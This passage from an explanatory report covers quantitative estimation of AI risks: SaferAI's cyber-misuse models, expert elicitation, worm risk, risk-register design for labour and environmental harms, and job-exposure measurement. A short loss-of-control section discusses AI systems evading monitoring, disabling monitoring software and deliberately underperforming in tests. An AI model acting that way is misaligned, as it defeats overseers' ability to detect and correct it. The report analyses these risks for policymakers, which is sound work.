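5. Ask experts how each factor changes as AI improves. A typical question is: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, what is the chance that criminals using it complete this step?
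6. Combine the answers with a Bayesian network and Monte Carlo simulation.

The method is meant for the four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess, and its designers do not claim that it works for gradual harms such as labour disruption.

In the second step, narrow questions are easier to answer and help show where attacks tend to fail. But a list of explicit attack steps will leave out some routes that an expert answering a broader question would have allowed for. If experts imagine different ways of completing the same step, the combined estimates may also not describe any attack that could really happen.

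SaferAI tested the third step by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and one scenario, and a reviewer who can spot a planted error may still accept an honest mistake that looks plausible.

In the last step, the computer draws all the values in each run from a single expert. If one expert is pessimistic about everything, some runs will therefore have bad values for every factor. Such runs would be rare if the computer mixed the experts' answers.

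### The nine cyber models

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Some of the models come in pairs that differ in the size of the target, such as the two for ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock files and demand payment) on small and on large companies.

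Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 specialists and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates per round under the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that price, all nine scenarios would have cost about $90,000, which is little for an AI developer or a government. The shortage of people who understand both AI and cybersecurity is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than money.

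The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they overlooked this baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. It also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with people. The baseline for that scenario is 10 criminal groups each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% success rate and $0.8 million of damage per successful attack, or about $102 million a year in total. The simulated experts' answers give the following yearly losses with AI.

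| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that solves all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, whereas the $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses. The two are not comparable, so their closeness does not mean that AI had no effect. Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing averages, which the large losses at the top of the range pull upwards. For late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

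In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with late-2025 AI than without it. The estimate rose most for fraud by amateurs, because AI helps them write personalised emails and gather information about victims. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But skilled attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help, so AI should not reduce the risk in this way. Murray and colleagues also found that the language model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which cut off the large losses and lowered the average. Most of the decrease in both cases is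 therefore probably an error.

On the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total losses were much larger than the model's, in some cases more than ten times as large. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI system, and its five specialists agreed with each other more than the nine human experts did. Nobody knows the true figures, so the experts' estimates may have been too high. Even so, the differences are a good reason not to treat the estimates for the other eight scenarios as if they came from experts.

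The most useful findings may be about where attacks fail. SaferAI calculated from the human estimates that, without AI, criminals have more trouble gaining higher permissions inside a network than moving between its computers, but with late-2025 AI, moving between computers is harder. Like the Reactor Safety Study's finding about small leaks, this can guide defences even if the total risk estimate is wrong.

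### Roger's objection

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this approach is more accurate than describing an AI system to experts and asking how much damage they expect each year. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether the analyst has included every factor that could greatly change the total, and that SaferAI's models omit several. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If companies lose a lot of money, they will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. Attackers may also run out of easy targets, while defenders use AI to repair their own software. Experts can take all this into account when they estimate total damage.

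The omissions can matter more than the details the models include. In the invented example above, the expected loss with AI is $340 million a year. If high profits attract 300 attackers instead of 150, it rises to $680 million. If better defences reduce the success rate to 8%, it falls to $216 million.

SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research on elicitation supports breaking questions up, though they conceded that this research may not apply to their kind of modelling. They also worried that experts answering one broad question would each have a different scenario in mind. Above all, they argued that a single total does not show where the risk comes from, so it is little help in choosing defences. They agreed that their models' biggest weakness is probably that they treat the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed, but were not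 confident that direct questions would handle this better.

Roger also pointed out that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree with how the model combines the answers. The organisers hide that disagreement when they choose the model themselves. This is a strong argument for always asking experts about the total as well. A large gap between their direct estimate and the model's total would mean that the model is missing something, or that the experts have not thought through what their answers imply. SaferAI would like to ask about the total but has so far lacked the time and money.

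### A survey that used both methods

Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked both kinds of question in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI on malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. In 2017, the WannaCry worm did roughly $1 billion of damage and NotPetya did roughly $10 billion. They are the only two worms since 2009 to pass $1 billion, which implies a chance of about 13% per year of a worm that damaging.

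Their risk model is much simpler than SaferAI's. It has five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, the chance of an attack (pᵢ) is the chance that its members are able to launch a major worm times the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. The expected loss is then:

Expected loss from the first major worm = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage

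The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. If two classes each have a 20% chance of attacking and the others have none, this chance is 36%. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss is $3.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti model only the first major attack because that attack would change the risk of later ones, either by prompting better defences or by inspiring imitators. This avoids part of Roger's objection but leaves out the damage from any later attacks.

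They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to compare a world without further AI progress with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the rare, powerful code that such a worm needs. They assumed that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards. In the risk model, which assumed a worm would cause between $1 billion and $150 billion of damage, expected losses rose by roughly $1–10 billion a year. When respondents estimated the risk directly, their median probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the scenario with AI progress. Their median expected losses were two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

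The two methods therefore agree that the added risk is in the billions of dollars, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The direct loss estimates cover all attacks in the year, while the risk model covers only one attack. The same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same 16-page briefing, so they could have made the same mistakes in both. The survey was also small, with 13 superforecasters and 8 experts in its first round and only 4 experts in its second.

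The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was dramatically better at writing such code in 2026. They do not think AI has met their full condition, since Anthropic had not released a version without strong safeguards. An analyst can still use the respondents' risk estimates, because they assume that AI reaches this level, whenever that happens.

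### Independence, missing scenarios and validation

In SaferAI's models, each step of an attack depends on the one before, but the four main factors are independent of one another. This independence affects both the average and the range of the estimate. Suppose each factor in the $340 million example has a 90% chance of being between half and double its central value. If the errors are unrelated, a simulation with lognormal distributions (which are symmetrical in multiples) gives a 90% range of $85 million to $1.4 billion and an average of about $490 million. If the central values stay the same but all four factors tend to be too high or too low together, the range is $21 million to $5.4 billion and the average is $1.4 billion.

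A common cause could easily produce such errors. For example, if AI is better at attacks than its benchmark scores suggest, more people will attempt them, more attempts will succeed, and each success may do more damage. Statistical tools can link these factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and SaferAI was not sure that the extra guesses would improve the result.

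Missing routes also make the estimates too low. Engineers often add a "leak" probability to cover unmodelled routes to the outcome, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. In the invented example, a 2% chance of success by some other route would raise the success rate without AI from 6% to 7.9% and the expected loss from $60 million to $79 million.

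The nine models also leave out whole scenarios, so they do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. SaferAI chose them partly because similar attacks had happened before. A completely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero, so the analyst cannot scale up past figures and must estimate the number of attackers and attempts from scratch. Extreme losses also need a separate model, because the experts gave ranges for average damage, not for the worst single attack.

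SaferAI has not yet tested its models against real incidents, but it did check whether the baseline for ransomware was plausible. The figures imply that each member of a criminal group earns roughly $150,000 a year, which is believable, but a bad model could also produce a believable income.

A better test would be to publish predictions before the results of an experiment are known, such as a trial comparing people who attempt a task with and without AI. Crime data could also test the models. One of SaferAI's models predicts that groups will carry out many more ransomware attacks once AI can solve all the tasks in one of its benchmarks, and security companies should be able to see such an increase. It would be hard to prove that AI caused the increase, because AI systems, criminals' habits and defences all change at once. But if a model predicted a tenfold rise in losses and losses did not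 rise, analysts would have good reason to revise it.

### When AI outgrows the benchmarks

SaferAI's two benchmarks are Cybench, a set of puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companers had paid people to find. SaferAI's simulations in October 2025 used top scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Scores can rise quickly. Murray and colleagues note that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved only 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. Once AI systems can solve all the tasks, a risk model that depends on these scores gives the same estimate for all of them, even if some are much more capable than others. Analysts then need harder tasks, and their experts have to estimate the new levels.

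Using other kinds of evidence would make the estimates less dependent on any one test. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to combine benchmark results with findings from red teams (people who try to make an AI system misbehave) and other evaluations. Analysts would update the networks as new evidence arrives. The researchers also criticise AI companies for setting limits that have little connection to specific threats.

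Their worked example is phishing, in which criminals use deceptive messages to obtain money or passwords. They consider how AI changes the realism, personalisation and volume of the messages, and how it helps people block them. SaferAI's models leave out AI's help with blocking because they hold defences constant.

An invented example shows how updating works. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the success rate of phishing. A group of banks then reports a jump in fraud. She thinks that such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if AI has doubled the success rate and a 20% chance if it hasn't. Her new probability is:

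(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%

This lets her use evidence from outside benchmarks, but she still has to judge how likely the report was in each case. Jackson and colleagues offer a way to organise such judgments but do not propose a single limit for cyber risk.

### The catastrophe entry

An analyst can estimate the first entry in the imaginary national register the same way. Suppose the catastrophe is an attack that kills 50,000 people, a loss the government values at $500 billion (all figures in this example are invented).

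| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to carry out such an attack | 10 | 10 |
| Chance per year that a given group tries | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an attack per year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 7,100 |

All three inputs are uncertain. If each has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 4.6 of its central value, and the errors are independent, a simulation gives a 90% range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500 for the yearly chance of the event with AI. The government used the same range earlier to judge two screening programmes.

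The average of the simulated probabilities is about 1 in 2,000, well above the central estimate of 1 in 7,100, because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones. The analyst should use the average to calculate expected loss. It gives about $250 million a year with AI and $90 million without, so the uplift is about $160 million. The central estimate would give only $70 million a year with AI. The $50 million screening programme breaks even at 1 in 2,000, so it would roughly pay for itself if the analyst uses the average but look like a waste of money if they use the central estimate.

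The table also helps the analyst decide what to study next. Experiments can test whether AI helps people complete particular tasks, which is evidence about the chance of success. They provide almost no evidence about how many groups want to kill thousands of people or how often they would try. The government needs its intelligence agencies to estimate those figures, and more AI benchmarks would not help much.

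### Loss of control

Loss of control is harder to estimate than misuse because its baseline risk without AI is zero. Terrorists and criminals would do some harm without AI, so an analyst can estimate how much harm AI adds. For loss of control, all of the risk is uplift, so a statement such as "AI makes this five times more likely" has no meaning. There are also no records of how often AI systems have caused a catastrophe by escaping human control. Murray and colleagues think their method could extend to loss of control but acknowledge that the baseline step would work differently. SaferAI has since said that it is pursuing a much more qualitative approach.

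AI developers have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue that its system cannot disable the software that monitors it, or that staff would notice an attempt in time. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

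Analysts can also compare two versions of the same plan, such as releasing a system with and without an extra safeguard. Suppose one monitoring program misses 20% of an AI system's attempts to avoid human control, and a better one misses 5%. The better program cuts undetected attempts by three quarters, however common the attempts are. A developer can use this comparison to choose between safeguards even if it cannot estimate the total risk.

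The comparison assumes that the tests of the monitoring program are reliable, but in a loss-of-control scenario the AI system itself may undermine them. Murray and colleagues warn that if AI systems deliberately do badly in tests, every estimate that relies on those tests will be too low. More tests of the same kind would not correct this, so the model needs a separate estimate of the chance that a system is hiding its abilities.

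## Why labour and environmental harms do not fit a standard risk register

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI say their method suits risks where there is an actor and where analysts can break the event into a sequence of steps and measure the harm. They do not claim that it works for "diffuse risks" such as labour market disruption.

Job displacement and data-centre emissions meet the last condition fairly well, since governments already count unemployed people and tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they fail the other two. A standard risk register has the same limitation as SaferAI's method, because it records how likely an event is and how bad it would be.

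### No event to put a probability on

An insurance company with 400 claims clerks might give them an AI assistant in March and, in September, stop replacing those who leave. Two years later it could have 290 clerks without having dismissed anyone. The harm has no starting date, and there are no attempts for an analyst to count. Emissions also build up gradually. After a data centre opens, a gas power station runs for a few more hours each night, and each hour adds a little carbon dioxide to the air.

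When a harm has no distinct event to list, analysts can invent one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how people could gradually lose control of an economy that AI dominates. Its event is "AI displaces human labour", after which people lose their incomes and cannot afford basic needs. The map helps show how the harm could develop, but the "event" consists of many separate decisions by employers over years, so it has no meaningful probability.

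A numerical cut-off works better because it defines an event that either happens or doesn't, such as "unemployment averages more than 10% in 2030", and forecasters can put a probability on it. But a register with only this cut-off would treat 9.9% unemployment as harmless and 25% as no worse than 10.1%. The analyst needs the probabilities of exceeding several cut-offs, which together make an exceedance curve.

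### Certain harm of unknown size

Some displacement and some emissions are practically certain, so both harms go in a register's top likelihood band whether they are trivial or enormous. Only the severity rating then separates a small harm from a large one, and it is easy to choose the wrong rating. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. This works if the likelihood is also for that scenario. Suppose AI is 99% likely to displace at least some of a country's 20 million workers by 2035, the average forecast is 1.1 million, and there is a 5% chance of more than 3 million (all invented figures). A team that combines the 99% with the 3 million gets an expected loss of 2.97 million jobs, nearly three times the average forecast. Combining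 the certainty that data centres cause some emissions with the highest forecast of those emissions would be the same mistake.

### Many contributors

It is usually impossible to say how much of a gradual harm comes from one AI model. Suppose five developers sell models that process insurance claims equally well. If one withdrew its model, customers would switch to the other four, and 98% of the job losses would still happen. Each developer could truthfully say that its model accounts for only 2% of the losses. The five shares add up to 10%, even though none of the losses would happen without the five models. Dividing the losses by market share gives figures that add up to 100%, but they don't show what would change if one developer acted differently.

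Emissions are easier to divide because data centres meter their electricity. But the combined demand of 30 data centres may keep a coal power station open when no single one would have made a difference.

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) argues that rules for individual AI systems can't catch this kind of harm, because it comes from many systems that each comply with the rules. Incident reporting has a similar gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report, and an earlier comparison of Californian and EU rules found the same.

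Developers also have less reason to prevent harms that nobody can trace to them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce.

### Gains for other people

An attack on a water supply benefits almost nobody except the attackers, but an AI system that answers customers' calls may put 2,000 people out of work while making a service cheaper for millions. Bengio and colleagues note that productivity gains and labour market risks often come from the same uses of AI. A data centre can likewise bring tax revenue to one town while adding to air pollution near a power station in another.

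If the call system saves customers $300 million and costs workers $200 million (again invented figures), the net gain is $100 million. A register that recorded only this total would show no harm, even though workers would still be $200 million worse off. It should record the gain and the loss separately, along with the group affected by each.

### Responses from governments and markets

Governments, companies and workers can respond to a gradual harm while it is happening. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, people may buy more of it, and law firms may end up hiring. A government may pay for retraining. Companies may meet higher demand for electricity by building wind farms or by keeping old gas power stations open. If the law caps total emissions from power stations, extra emissions caused by data centres may force cuts elsewhere.

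Attackers and defenders adapt too, as Roger pointed out about SaferAI's models, but over ten years the responses to a change can matter more than the change itself. These responses also make forecasts hard to check. A labour ministry might forecast 200,000 long-term unemployed, fund retraining in response, and end up with 120,000. The forecast may have been right about what would have happened without the retraining, but nobody can tell unless the forecasters wrote down which policies they were assuming.

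### Speed and distribution

The same number of job losses, or the same growth in electricity demand, can do more damage if it happens quickly. If AI eliminates 500,000 jobs over 20 years, employers could make many of the cuts as people retire. If it eliminates them over two years, many people would be looking for work at the same time. New wind and solar power can meet slow growth in electricity demand, but if demand grows quickly, old fossil-fuel power stations may have to meet it, so each unit of electricity causes more emissions.

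Who bears the harm, and where, also matters. Bengio and colleagues describe studies in which employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI but held steady or rose among older workers in the same occupations, so an average across all ages could show no change. A data centre that uses a lot of cooling water does more harm in a dry valley than beside a large lake, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same climate damage wherever a power station emits it.

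Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that averages can hide a harmed subgroup and that careless subgroup analysis gives unreliable results. An analyst who tests 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look affected purely by chance. The analyst should therefore choose a small number of groups for the register before seeing the data.

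### Thresholds and reviews that cover gradual harm

The Berkeley report on intolerable risks, published in February 2025, is one of the few attempts to set a threshold for labour harm. Its first draft covered only malicious use. After workshops with outside experts, Raman and colleagues added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, partly because they expected the cumulative effect of AI in important areas of life to cause harm.

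Their socioeconomic threshold applies to systems that can displace "a substantial number of jobs without adequate mitigations", such as a basic income, and leave "large subpopulations" in poverty and "with no means to subsist". They don't specify how many jobs or people, or over what period. They write that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators to agree on whether a model has crossed it. This one is not, since one evaluator might consider 50,000 jobs substantial while another might require 5 million. They are more precise about discrimination, suggesting that the ratio between outcomes for different groups should typically be between 0.8 and 1.2. They do present the thresholds as a starting point, and expect governments to help decide what level of harm is acceptable.

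The larger problem is that the threshold applies to AI systems, but the outcome depends mostly on employers and governments. Adding figures would not solve this. The same model could push people into destitution in a country without unemployment insurance but not in one with generous benefits, and no developer can introduce a basic income. If evaluators wait until large numbers of people have nothing to live on, they also lose the margin of safety that Raman and colleagues recommend elsewhere.

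Raman and colleagues set no threshold for environmental harm. In a footnote, they suggest tracking energy, water and carbon emissions, and weighing risks against benefits before calling an environmental risk intolerable. This weighing would be an extra test for environmental harm, because they maintain that no benefit can justify the intolerable risks they do cover.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* handles labour better. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a systemic risk whose size depends on how capable AI becomes, how fast it improves and how quickly employers adopt it. They suggest that governments monitor adoption, employment and wages by occupation, and the skills employers want. This approach suits a gradual harm much better than a single rating would, but the labour chapter gives no range for future job losses, so a ministry couldn't use it to fill in a register. The 2025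 edition also covered environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves them out because it concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Emissions fit neither that description nor the EU Code well, for much the same reason.

### Registers and frameworks built around events

Some organisations exclude gradual harms almost by definition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks that the company tracks most closely:

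- plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm;
- measurable: tests can measure the capabilities that lead to it;
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new: it was not possible with the tools of about 2021, at least at the same scale or cost;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

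Job displacement could easily be severe enough, but mass layoffs happened long before 2021, and they usually develop slowly enough for governments to repair some of the damage. Emissions are not new either, although the warming they cause is very hard to reverse. These criteria are sensible for deciding which dangerous capabilities to test before releasing a model, but poor for choosing the entries in a national register.

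OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and EU rules, includes a numerical test of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from "a single incident". If AI reduced the earnings of a million workers by $5,000 each, the $5 billion total would exceed the test's dollar threshold but would not come from a single incident.

The UK keeps gradual harms on a separate list. Its National Risk Register covers "acute" risks, events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The government removed "chronic" risks, including climate change and AI, from the register in August 2023, as Owen (2023) reported in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks. It explains that the usual probabilistic assessments are "less effective" for long-lasting,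 systemic problems, so officials used evidence reviews, scenarios and workshops instead.

The government is right that these risks need a different method, but it could still have estimated some of them. The AI entry mentions job displacement, lower income tax revenue, inequality and energy use without estimating any of them. Officials can use it to think about the future, but not to decide how many retraining places to fund. The list of chronic risks is still connected to the main register, because officials who update the register must show how chronic risks make emergencies worse.

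### Whether AI risk managers should handle these harms

There is a reasonable case for leaving labour and environmental harms to the departments that already deal with them. Chin writes that much of the work on displacement would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A labour ministry can support a clerk who loses her job without knowing whether the cause was a chatbot or a recession. A carbon tax works equally well on a data centre and a steelworks. AI safety specialists know little about unemployment support or carbon taxes, and a register that covers everything may distract them from the dangers they understand best.

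Li and colleagues, however, argue that leaving gradual harms out makes people underestimate them. They say this "trajectory neglect" occurs because disasters are easier to picture, gradual harms are harder to trace to a cause, and measuring gradual harms requires choices about baselines and time periods. They want uncertainty about a gradual harm to lead to better study rather than a lower priority, but they do not claim that gradual harms are worse than catastrophes. Their position paper draws mainly on research into social media, so it is weak evidence about jobs, and job loss is already a widely recognised concern. Still, their reasons explain fairly well why registers rarely contain a usable estimate of job loss.

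Moving a harm to another list can also leave it without an assessment for a while. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the 2023 change by calling for a timely and thorough assessment of chronic risks over 15 to 25 years. The government took almost two years to publish one.

The best solution is probably to separate the estimate from the response. A labour ministry knows how to count and support unemployed people, but it needs help from AI specialists to judge how soon AI will be able to do an accountant's work. The AI register should therefore contain the estimate and name the labour ministry as the owner. The same division would work for emissions, where AI specialists can forecast the demand for computing and the energy or environment ministry can decide how to respond.

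### Rewriting the entry

A typical bad entry reads "AI causes mass unemployment: possible, severe". It needs four changes:

1. Replace the event with a variable that someone already measures, such as the unemployment rate.
2. Add a counterfactual path, which is a forecast of that variable without further adoption of AI.
3. Estimate the difference AI makes at several stated dates, as a range of outcomes with probabilities.
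4. Break the estimate down by group.

The new entry is for an imaginary country with 20 million workers, 2.5 million of them under 25.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measured variable | Unemployment rate, yearly average, from the national labour force survey |
| Path without further AI adoption | 5% in 2028, 2030 and 2035 |
| Percentage points AI adds in 2028 | Median 0.2; 80% range 0 to 0.8 |
| Percentage points AI adds in 2030 | Median 0.5; 80% range −0.2 to 2.5 |
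| Percentage points AI adds in 2035 | Median 1; 80% range −0.5 to 6 |
| Chance that AI adds more than 5 points | Under 1% in 2028; 3% in 2030; 12% in 2035 |
| Breakdown by age, central case for 2030 | Under 25: 2 points; 25 and over: 0.3 points |
| Contributors | All AI systems together |
| Policies assumed | Benefits and training programmes as of January 2027 |
| Gains | Lower prices and higher output, with a separate estimate of who receives them |
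| Owner | Labour ministry, with forecasts of AI progress from outside specialists |
| Next review | Every six months |

*Invented figures, for illustration.*

The new entry defines "mass unemployment" as AI adding more than five percentage points to the unemployment rate, or a million people, and replaces "possible" with a 12% probability in 2035. It also describes the more likely outcomes, which the old entry left out. The median increase for 2035 is one point, or 200,000 people. The ranges for 2030 and 2035 include negative numbers because AI could create more jobs than it eliminates. For 2030, the ministry can plan for about 100,000 extra unemployed people and prepare a reserve scheme for 500,000, the top of the range.

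The breakdown shows that about half of the extra unemployment in 2030 would fall on workers under 25, who are only an eighth of the workforce, and a single score could hide this. Kandasamy proposes a welfare index that multiplies measures of agency, wellbeing and economic stability. In a simulation, software agents that learned to maximise the index scored well with a lot of automation and little redistribution. Kandasamy concludes that the index needs a separate minimum level of redistribution.

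The weakest part of the new entry is the counterfactual path, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. If unemployment reaches 7% in 2030, AI may have added two points, or a recession may have done so. Analysts can compare occupations or regions that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, but their estimates will remain uncertain. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work or accept lower pay, so the register needs a second entry for lost earnings.

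An emissions entry can take the same form. The variable would be the tonnes of carbon dioxide that power stations emit each year, with one path that includes demand from AI data centres and one that doesn't. Local air pollution and water use need their own variables, broken down by area.

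## Estimating how many jobs AI will displace, and how fast

To replace the invented unemployment figures in that register entry with real estimates, an analyst has to trace five steps. AI becomes able to do some of a job's tasks, employers adopt it, it takes over work people used to do, employers hire fewer people or dismiss some, and the people affected spend time out of work before finding something else. Even if AI becomes able to do tasks in many jobs, the number of people who end up out of work may be small.

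| Step | What the analyst needs to know | Available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which tasks AI could do or speed up | Ratings of the tasks in each occupation | Ratings go out of date as AI improves |
| Adoption | Which employers use AI, and for which jobs | Surveys of workers and businesses; AI companies' usage records | Each AI company sees only its own customers |
| Automated tasks | Whether AI replaces a worker's effort or supports it | Usage records; tests of AI on real freelance projects | Usage records don't show what the employer does next |
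| Hiring and layoffs | Whether employers need fewer people | Payroll records, household surveys, job adverts | Recessions and interest rates move the same numbers |
| Re-employment | How long people are out of work, and what they do next | Household surveys that follow people from month to month | Samples are small, and some people stop looking |

The most widely quoted figures about AI and jobs concern only the first step.

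### How exposure scores are made

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI. They used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and a language model judged whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

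Suppose a payroll clerk divides her time equally between four tasks. A language model alone could speed up entering timesheets and answering routine questions, so each scores 1. It would need extra software to speed up reconciling records, so that scores 0.5. Settling disputes in person scores 0. The clerk's exposure is 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5%.

By this method, 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. These figures describe what one model could do in early 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found that policy studies still use the scores to decide which workers and regions are at risk. Updating the scores is difficult because they depend on which model does the rating. When another team gave three recent models the same instructions, their estimates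 of average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

### Why a high score does not mean a lost job

Employers may not use AI for a task even when it could help. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) reports that the company had not seen anyone use its Claude models for this. The law may require a pharmacist, or the pharmacy's software may not connect to an AI system.

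When employers use AI, faster work can raise employment as well as lower it. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for a tax return and the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs half as many hours of accountants' work. If lower prices bring in two and a half times as many clients, it needs 25% more hours than before it used AI.

Tasks also depend on one another. A clerk whose employer automates three of her four tasks may keep her job because somebody still has to do the fourth. But a list of separate tasks can make a job look safer than it is. Lund and colleagues describe research that models work as a sequence of steps, in which AI takes over several neighbouring steps at once and the employer bundles the rest into a different job.

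Earlier scores have a poor record. Anthropic cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. A 2013 study by Frey and Osborne put 47% of American occupations at high risk from computers. Later studies of the tasks within each occupation lowered the high-risk share to between 9% and 14% across rich countries, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026).

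Exposed workers are also not always the most vulnerable, because they tend to have more savings and more transferable skills than other workers, which helps them find new jobs. Lund and colleagues report that the people most at risk belong to smaller groups with high exposure and little ability to adapt. A ministry planning retraining needs more than exposure scores to identify those groups.

### Scores that include use and adoption

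Anthropic's "observed exposure" covers the first three steps of the chain. It counts a task only if a language model could speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. Tasks that people hand over to the model completely get full weight, and tasks they do with its help get half. If the payroll clerk's employer has automated timesheets and she answers questions with AI's help, her score is 1.5 out of 4, or 37.5%, down from 62.5%.

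The difference is large in real occupations too. Language models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Anthropic saw enough use to count only 33% as covered. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Official US projections of job growth to 2034 are slightly lower for occupations with higher observed exposure, by 0.6 percentage points for every 10 points of exposure. The projections show no such relationship with the 2023 scores.

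This is a better guide to where displacement might start, but it doesn't show how many jobs AI will displace. It also reflects Claude's customers, who write a lot of software, so it may miss jobs where people prefer other companies' models.

Lund and colleagues review other improvements. One team combined five older scores and explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, far more than any single score did. Another team distinguished between automation that removes the easy parts of a job and automation that removes the expert parts, and found that only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

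Projections that include a future adoption rate need more caution. Gupta and Kumar multiply AI's capability at each task by the share of the workflow it can handle and by an adoption rate that rises along an S-shaped curve. They project that 93% of 236 office, legal, sales and healthcare occupations will face at least "moderate" risk in the San Francisco area by 2030. But this result mostly reflects the adoption curves, which they chose partly by judging how advanced each region is. The curves put adoption in 2030 at about 91% in San Francisco and 69% in New York. An occupation that scores 0.40 in San Francisco would therefore score 0.30 in New York, below the 0.35 cut-off for moderate risk, even if AI were equally good at the work in both cities.

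### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from the payroll data of ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed with ADP from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the 2023 scores, and compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

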